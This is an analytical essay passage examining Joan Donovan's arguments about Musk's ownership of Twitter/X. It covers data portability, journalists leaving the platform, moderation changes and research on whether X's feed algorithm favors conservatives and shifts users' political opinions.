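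Donovan wanted social media users to be able to take their posts and their network with them when they left a platform, and compared this to keeping a phone number when changing phone companies. People who switched used to lose their number and had to give everyone a new one, so many stayed with a company they disliked. After a law let customers keep their numbers, Donovan told Legum, switching became easy and new businesses appeared.

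The comparison works well for how hard it is to switch, but keeping a phone number was enough because the phone companies already connected each other's calls. A customer who moved could still talk to everyone who had stayed behind. Social networks mostly don't connect to each other. Data portability, the ability to take one's data along, would give a departing user a copy of their posts and perhaps a list of followers, but those followers would still be on X and would not see anything the user posted elsewhere. To get the result Donovan described, the law would also have to require interoperability, meaning that networks connect to each other.

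Interoperability brings its own problems. A service that accepts posts from X also accepts X's moderation standards, unless it filters or blocks those posts. Moving a person's network also means moving other people's details, which some of them may not want. Donovan doesn't go into either problem in her short interviews.

Donovan named as a model the Augmenting Compatibility and Competition by Enabling Service Switching Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Mark Warner had introduced in 2019. It would have required the largest platforms to offer portability and interoperability, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2021. Even if it had passed, it might not have helped Twitter's users, because it covered only platforms with more than 100 million monthly users in the United States, and Twitter probably had fewer.

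### Leaving together or staying put

Without such a law, Donovan gave journalists two different kinds of advice. In the talk that Nieman Reports published, Donovan said that Twitter would be "completely irrelevant" if journalists weren't using it, and compared the site to an empty library where someone had to write every book and put it on the shelf. Donovan argued that if journalists organized and moved, politicians would not stay behind to talk to each other, and suggested that journalists build their own network, perhaps one where anybody could comment but only verified journalists could post.

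A few weeks later Donovan sounded much less hopeful, telling Harvard Kennedy School that people had "invested too much there to move somewhere else". When Legum said it was hard to abandon an audience he had been building since 2008, Donovan agreed that walking away "just doesn't feel right". Older news organizations got most of their social media traffic from Facebook and could leave Twitter whenever they liked, but newsletters and young outlets needed it to find readers.

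Donovan could consistently believe that leaving would work for journalists as a group and that it was a bad idea for many of them individually. A newsletter that leaves alone loses its readers and changes nothing. If most journalists left together, readers and politicians would have a reason to follow, and each outlet would lose much less. But there is no one to organize a joint departure. Donovan had complained in the same talk that news organizations would not even share a competitor's accurate report, and these organizations would have had to agree on when to leave and where to go. The large ones could most easily have gone first, but they also had the least need of a replacement.

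Events since then fit the pessimistic half better. Aaron Rupar, one of the journalists suspended in December 2022, gained many followers on a new Mastodon account within hours and told NPR that the consequences were "pretty positive overall". He still returned to Twitter, though he planned to put more effort into building a following elsewhere. Donovan had told Legum that people were doing this, trying other platforms without leaving Twitter. Rupar also had the publicity of a suspension to help him, which most journalists would not have.

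Some news organizations left. NPR stopped posting in April 2023, after Twitter labeled it state-affiliated media, and the *Guardian* stopped in November 2024, two days after it published Donovan's essay. Both are large and well known, the sort of organization that Donovan had said was in a position to leave. They left a year and a half apart, each for its own reasons, so we can learn little from them about what a coordinated departure would have done.

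Besides Mastodon, people who wanted to leave X could later join Threads, which Meta opened in July 2023, or Bluesky, which stopped requiring invitations in February 2024. More choice helps an individual who is fed up with X, but it makes it harder for a group to leave together, because its members have to agree on one destination. Donovan had expected things to be "fractured for a while". The number of people who join these services is a poor test of Donovan's argument, since someone can open a Bluesky account and still read X every day. A better test would be whether politicians and their staff stop making news on X once enough reporters have gone, but journalists have never left in the numbers needed to find out.

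By late 2024 Donovan was giving more modest advice, which a reporter could follow alone and without giving up an audience on X. Donovan told PEN America that journalists should not contact sources on X, because people inside the company could read their direct messages, and should move those conversations to Signal, an encrypted messaging app, as fast as they could.

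## The owner's politics, the feed and elections

In late 2022 Donovan told Legum about a live audio conversation on Twitter in which someone asked Musk why he had bought the company. Musk first said he was tired of Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder and former chief executive, having all the power. Asked a follow-up question, he said he wanted that power. Donovan concluded that readers should pay attention to who owns the place where they get their news and how it makes money. If Musk was "deciding on content moderation personally", she said, they would have to sort through more rumor and misinformation to find accurate reports.

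At that point Donovan worried about the quality of news and said little about Musk's party politics. Two years later, in the *Guardian*, she focused mainly on his politics.

### News on Twitter after the sale

The news sites that people linked to on Twitter became slightly less reliable. *Declining information quality under new platform governance* used scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites from 0 to 100 for accuracy and journalistic standards. The *Wall Street Journal* gets 100 and the conspiracy site Infowars gets 7.5. For each month from January 2022 to April 2023, the researchers averaged the scores of all the news sites linked to, once for a fixed panel of registered US voters and once for a random tenth of all tweets.

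The panel's average had been rising by about a third of a point a month. It dropped 1.45 points when Musk took over and then fell by a little over a third of a point a month. The random tenth had a similar drop and then a slower decline. These changes are small relative to an average of about 84, and about 90 percent of the links still went to high-quality sources. The data cover what people shared, which may differ from what they saw.

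*What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) describes a study of what 900 users saw in their feeds. About 90 percent of the news came from sites rated "mixed" or "high" for factual reporting. The news leaned slightly left of center, and that had not changed six months after the sale.

The amount of news people saw may matter more. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred American users would get in each of X's two feeds. The "Following" feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. In the "For you" feed, which is the default, an algorithm chooses and orders posts, including some from accounts the user doesn't follow. News organizations wrote 27 percent of the posts in the "Following" feed and 11 percent in the "For you" feed. This gap fits Donovan's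 warning better than the small drop in link quality does, but without a similar recording from before the sale, it is hard to say how much of the gap Musk caused.

### The argument of the Guardian essay

Donovan's essay came out six days after the 2024 election. As Currier reproduces it, the essay begins with rumors, from the weeks before the vote, that immigrants were plotting against the right, that millions of excess ballots were circulating in California, and that malicious algorithms had corrupted the voting machines.

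Donovan argues that in 2016 anonymous accounts spread this kind of material and bots made it look popular. By 2024 it no longer needed anonymous accounts, and the owners of the platforms that carried it had "direct access to the Oval Office". Donovan says owners matter so much because a feed algorithm determines what people see and when, so whoever controls it can act as editor for everyone on the platform. She says the political opinions of Musk and Zuckerberg are now "directly embedded in their algorithms".

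Donovan calls this a form of "technofascism". In the essay, she uses the word to mean that technology executives build their political beliefs into the design of their platforms, and that the technology then serves to suppress political speech and "to repress the organization of resistance to the state or capitalism". An owner who merely promotes his own opinions would meet the first half of this definition, but not obviously the second half, about suppression.

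The examples that follow the definition are all about Meta. Instagram had reportedly shown posts containing the word "vote" to fewer people. Threads had suspended journalists for reporting what Trump's former chief of staff said about Trump's admiration of Hitler. It also had a politics filter that was "turned on by default", according to the passage Currier quotes. The suspensions are the best example. We can learn little about Zuckerberg's politics from a filter on all political posts, except perhaps that he wanted fewer of them on Threads.

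Donovan was right about Musk's access to the president. Within four days of the essay, Iyer (2024) reported in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* that Musk was joining Trump's calls with foreign leaders and that Trump had picked him to lead a new Department of Government Efficiency. But Musk had spent more than $200 million on getting Trump elected, which might have been enough to gain him that access without X.

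Donovan described a less simple shift from bots to platform owners when speaking to PEN America. By 2020, Donovan said, the platforms were breaking up networks of bots, and people around Trump then spread the claim of a stolen election without relying on anonymous accounts. Musk didn't own Twitter yet, but by 2024 the owner of a large platform had joined in.

Musk repeated one of the rumors on Donovan's list. At a Trump rally, he suggested it was "a heck of a coincidence" that Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, used Dominion voting machines. WNYC Studios' *Toxic Election Lies Spread, Jeff Bezos Sows Chaos at The Post* notes that this conspiracy theory had already cost Fox News about $787 million. But Musk said it from a stage, as any rich supporter of a candidate could have done.

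### The Springfield rumor

Donovan's main example from the 2024 campaign is the false story that migrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating their neighbors' pets. She called it the biggest disinformation campaign of the year and said it began a few days before the debate with Kamala Harris in which Trump repeated it. His running mate, J.D. Vance, later acknowledged "to some degree", in Donovan's words, that the narrative mattered more than the events.

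Donovan saw this as a classic case of someone in power blaming a social problem on people who have little access to the media and cannot easily answer back. He makes them seem inhuman and then offers himself as the solution. Donovan contrasted this with ordinary political arguments, such as those over tariffs or grocery prices.

In this account, politicians are almost entirely responsible for spreading the rumor, and Donovan mentions neither Musk nor X. A presidential candidate who says something in a televised debate doesn't need an algorithm to make it famous. X may well have helped spread the rumor before the debate, but showing that would require comparing how far the posts traveled under X's ranking with how far they would have traveled in a chronological feed. Springfield is a good example of disinformation becoming open, which was the first half of Donovan's argument in the *Guardian*,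 but we can learn very little from it about platform owners.

### Whose views the moderation followed

The largest study of Musk's control over the rules came out in *New Media & Society* in March 2026. João Magalhães, Clara Iglesias Keller and Robert Gorwa analyzed more than 1,500 events in the company's transformation, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *From Mainstream Platform to Far-Right Network?* (2026). The events run from early 2022 to early 2025. The researchers divide the change into three stages, which Jones (2026) summarizes in *Musk's Twitter takeover highlights dangers of owner-dominated social media platforms*. Twitter first got rid of many safety teams and advisory groups. Musk then took over big decisions, including which content to promote. Finally, he used these powers to help political groups he supported and to weaken his critics. The researchers call the result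 "platform illiberalism".

The second stage is hard to dispute, since Musk settled Trump's return and the journalists' suspensions by running polls on his own account. The third stage depends much more on interpretation, because a list of events can show who made a decision more easily than why. Magalhães had already reached much the same conclusion in *Musk Reinvented Platform Power. We Should Take Heed* (2024), writing that on X "enforcing partisan bias is the point". The later study offers much more evidence for that view, but it wasn't a neutral test of it.

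According to Stray, X dropped its COVID-19 misinformation policy within days of the sale and its election integrity policy in 2023. The election policy had covered unverified claims of fraud and premature declarations of victory. It was written for claims like Donovan's examples about ballots and voting machines, so dropping it is probably the most direct link between a decision at X and the disinformation her essay describes. X kept most of its definition of hateful conduct but enforced it far less. Suspensions for hate speech fell from 104,565 accounts in the first half of 2022 to 2,326 in the second half of 2024.

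A Musk supporter could say that all this follows from a general belief in looser rules, which he announced before buying the company. A ban on unfounded fraud claims restrains whichever side loses, at least in principle. The journalists' suspensions are harder to explain that way. Moderation clearly followed Musk's views, but it is less clear how far those views were about speech and how far they were about political parties.

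### Whether the feed favored one side

Musk has reportedly had the feed changed for his own benefit at least once. In February 2023 his tweet about the Super Bowl did worse than a similar one from President Biden, and he had about 80 engineers work on boosting his posts, according to Graham and Andrejevic (2024). Magalhães quotes Musk referring to "adjustments to the uh … 'algorithm'". The change helped Musk rather than a party, but by the summer of 2024 much of what he posted was about Trump.

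Graham and Andrejevic looked for signs that X had done it again. They collected engagement figures for Musk and other prominent political accounts from 1 January to 25 October 2024. After Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July, views of his posts rose by 138 percent, retweets by 238 percent and likes by 186 percent. For the comparison accounts, the increases were 57, 152 and 130 percent.

To find the turning point, they used a statistical method that detects when a series departs from its earlier average. They then compared Musk's rise with that of the others, and Iyer puts his extra gain at about 6.4 million views. The timing makes this gain hard to interpret, because Musk endorsed Trump on the day someone tried to assassinate Trump. The comparison accounts correct for the excitement about the shooting, but the endorsement was news about Musk in particular and would have drawn Trump's supporters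 to his account without any help from engineers. Likes also rose faster than views, for Musk and for the others, so people who saw these posts were more likely to like them than before, which a boost in ranking alone would not cause.

The evidence was weaker when the two researchers compared 56,184 posts from popular Republican and Democratic accounts. Republican accounts gained about 950,000 extra views after mid-July, but retweets did not differ significantly between the parties. Graham wrote in 2026 that the playing field had tilted toward the right from then on, which is a rather confident reading of that result. Because X limited research data, the researchers also could not be sure they had every post. Joe Bak-Coleman, an outside researcher who read the paper, told Iyer it was hard to know whether the pattern was intentional or "a quirk of a warped algorithm".

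The recordings by Gauthier and colleagues are better evidence on the feed because they show what the same person would see with and without the algorithm. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts made up 32 percent and 33 percent. The algorithm favored conservatives, but its users still saw almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones.

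This tilt also predates Musk's ownership. A study of Twitter before the sale found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. In Canada it amplified the Conservatives' tweets by 167 percent and the Liberals' by 43 percent, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*. The socialist magazine Jacobin, in *Why Is X Showing Me Ben Shapiro Posts?* (2024), described the algorithm as having been "slanted against the Left for years". An algorithm that selects for engagement can favor one side because that side's posts get more of it, even if the company's managers don't share that side's politics.

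Stray thinks this is still happening. Right-wing accounts on X are fewer but larger, and right-wing users are more engaged. Left-leaning users used to post 45 percent more often than right-leaning users, but by 2024 they posted 5 percent less often. Stray guesses that Musk is not intervening to favor one side, but adds that nobody outside the company can be sure.

Another study, from shortly before Twitter was renamed X, seems to support Stray. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Twitter Algorithm Favors Right-Leaning Accounts*, the right's advantage in visibility disappeared once the researchers controlled for posting style, verification and attention from Musk. But an owner can favor a side by giving it attention, so controlling for Musk's attention removes part of what Donovan was complaining about.

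More recent tests have the same problem. In March 2026 the campaign group People vs. Big Tech set up new accounts before the French local elections, some interested in left-wing politicians and some in right-wing ones. It reported in *X and TikTok algorithms favour the far right* (2026) that both groups received far-right content, on X and also on TikTok, which Musk doesn't own. A 2025 Sky News investigation came closer to Donovan's claim, reporting that X boosted politicians Musk likes. Gizmodo's *Researchers Find That X's Algorithm Can Push Users to Lean More Conservative* mentions that investigation and a French police raid on X's offices in February 2026, part of an inquiry into possible manipulation of the algorithm. Musk called the inquiry politically motivated. He has also said that Grok now runs the feed, so measurements from 2023 may no longer describe it.

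Musk's supporters say that the old Twitter had a political slant, and they have some evidence. Among its American users, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about 20 percentage points. In October 2020, a few weeks before the election, Twitter blocked links to a news story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. The old algorithm's tilt to the right is evidence against them, but a company can lean one way in its moderation and another in its ranking. If they are right about the moderation, that supports Donovan's 2022 claim that the people in charge of a platform affect the news on it, but it also makes it harder to argue that Musk was the first to do so.

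### Whether the feed changed opinions

Even if X shows people more conservative posts, researchers need an experiment to find out whether people believe them. Gauthier and colleagues ran one without X's help. The survey company YouGov recruited active American users, and the researchers randomly assigned each to the chronological or the algorithmic feed. They paid participants to stay on that feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About 85 percent said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

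The important comparison is among 1,206 people who were using the chronological feed when the study began. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. That is a small change for one person but not trivial if it happens to millions.

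Moving people the other way, from the algorithm to the chronological feed, changed none of these opinions. The researchers think this is because of whom people follow. Users who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, and those accounts would stay in their feed if they later switched back. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ in some way that makes them react more strongly. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured traits but could not rule this out.

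The best evidence that feeds don't change political attitudes comes from the 2020 election, when researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one and found no effect on those attitudes. People often cite this result as proof that feeds don't persuade, but the experiment only tested turning an algorithm off, not turning one on. Turning the algorithm off had no effect on political attitudes on X either.

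Another experiment shows that the order of posts can also affect feelings. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers moved posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down in people's X feeds for ten days, and 1,256 people completed the experiment. According to Graham, reducing such posts changed how people felt about their political opponents by more than two points on a 100-point scale. Because the researchers chose the ranking, the experiment shows what an owner could do with a feed but doesn't show what Musk has done.

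### Opinions and votes

None of this shows that X won the election for Trump. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on which party people identified with, and opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, barely among Democrats. Strengthening Republicans' views may not gain their party many votes, although moving independents or getting more supporters to turn out could. The experiment also ended about ten months before Musk endorsed Trump, so it didn't measure the feed's effect during the campaign.

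The closest evidence on voting comes from an experiment with Facebook users during the 2020 election. People who deactivated their accounts reported votes that showed slightly less net support for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving a platform is also a much bigger change than switching feeds.

Donovan does not claim that X decided the result. She writes that Trump won "decisively" and that the disinformation about corrupt vote counts "turned out not to be necessary". Those rumors would mainly have been useful for contesting a defeat, as in 2020, so we can learn little from his victory about how well they would have worked. The larger his margin, the harder it is to credit X with the win, because the platform would have had to move more votes.

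Magalhães suggests another way Musk could benefit politically from owning X. Musk openly sided with far-right politicians in several countries on the platform, which showed them that he was an ally with the money and the will to help. This gave him influence over governments that could be worth more to his companies than the $44 billion he paid. It would work as long as politicians believed that X could help them, even if the feed changed very few votes.
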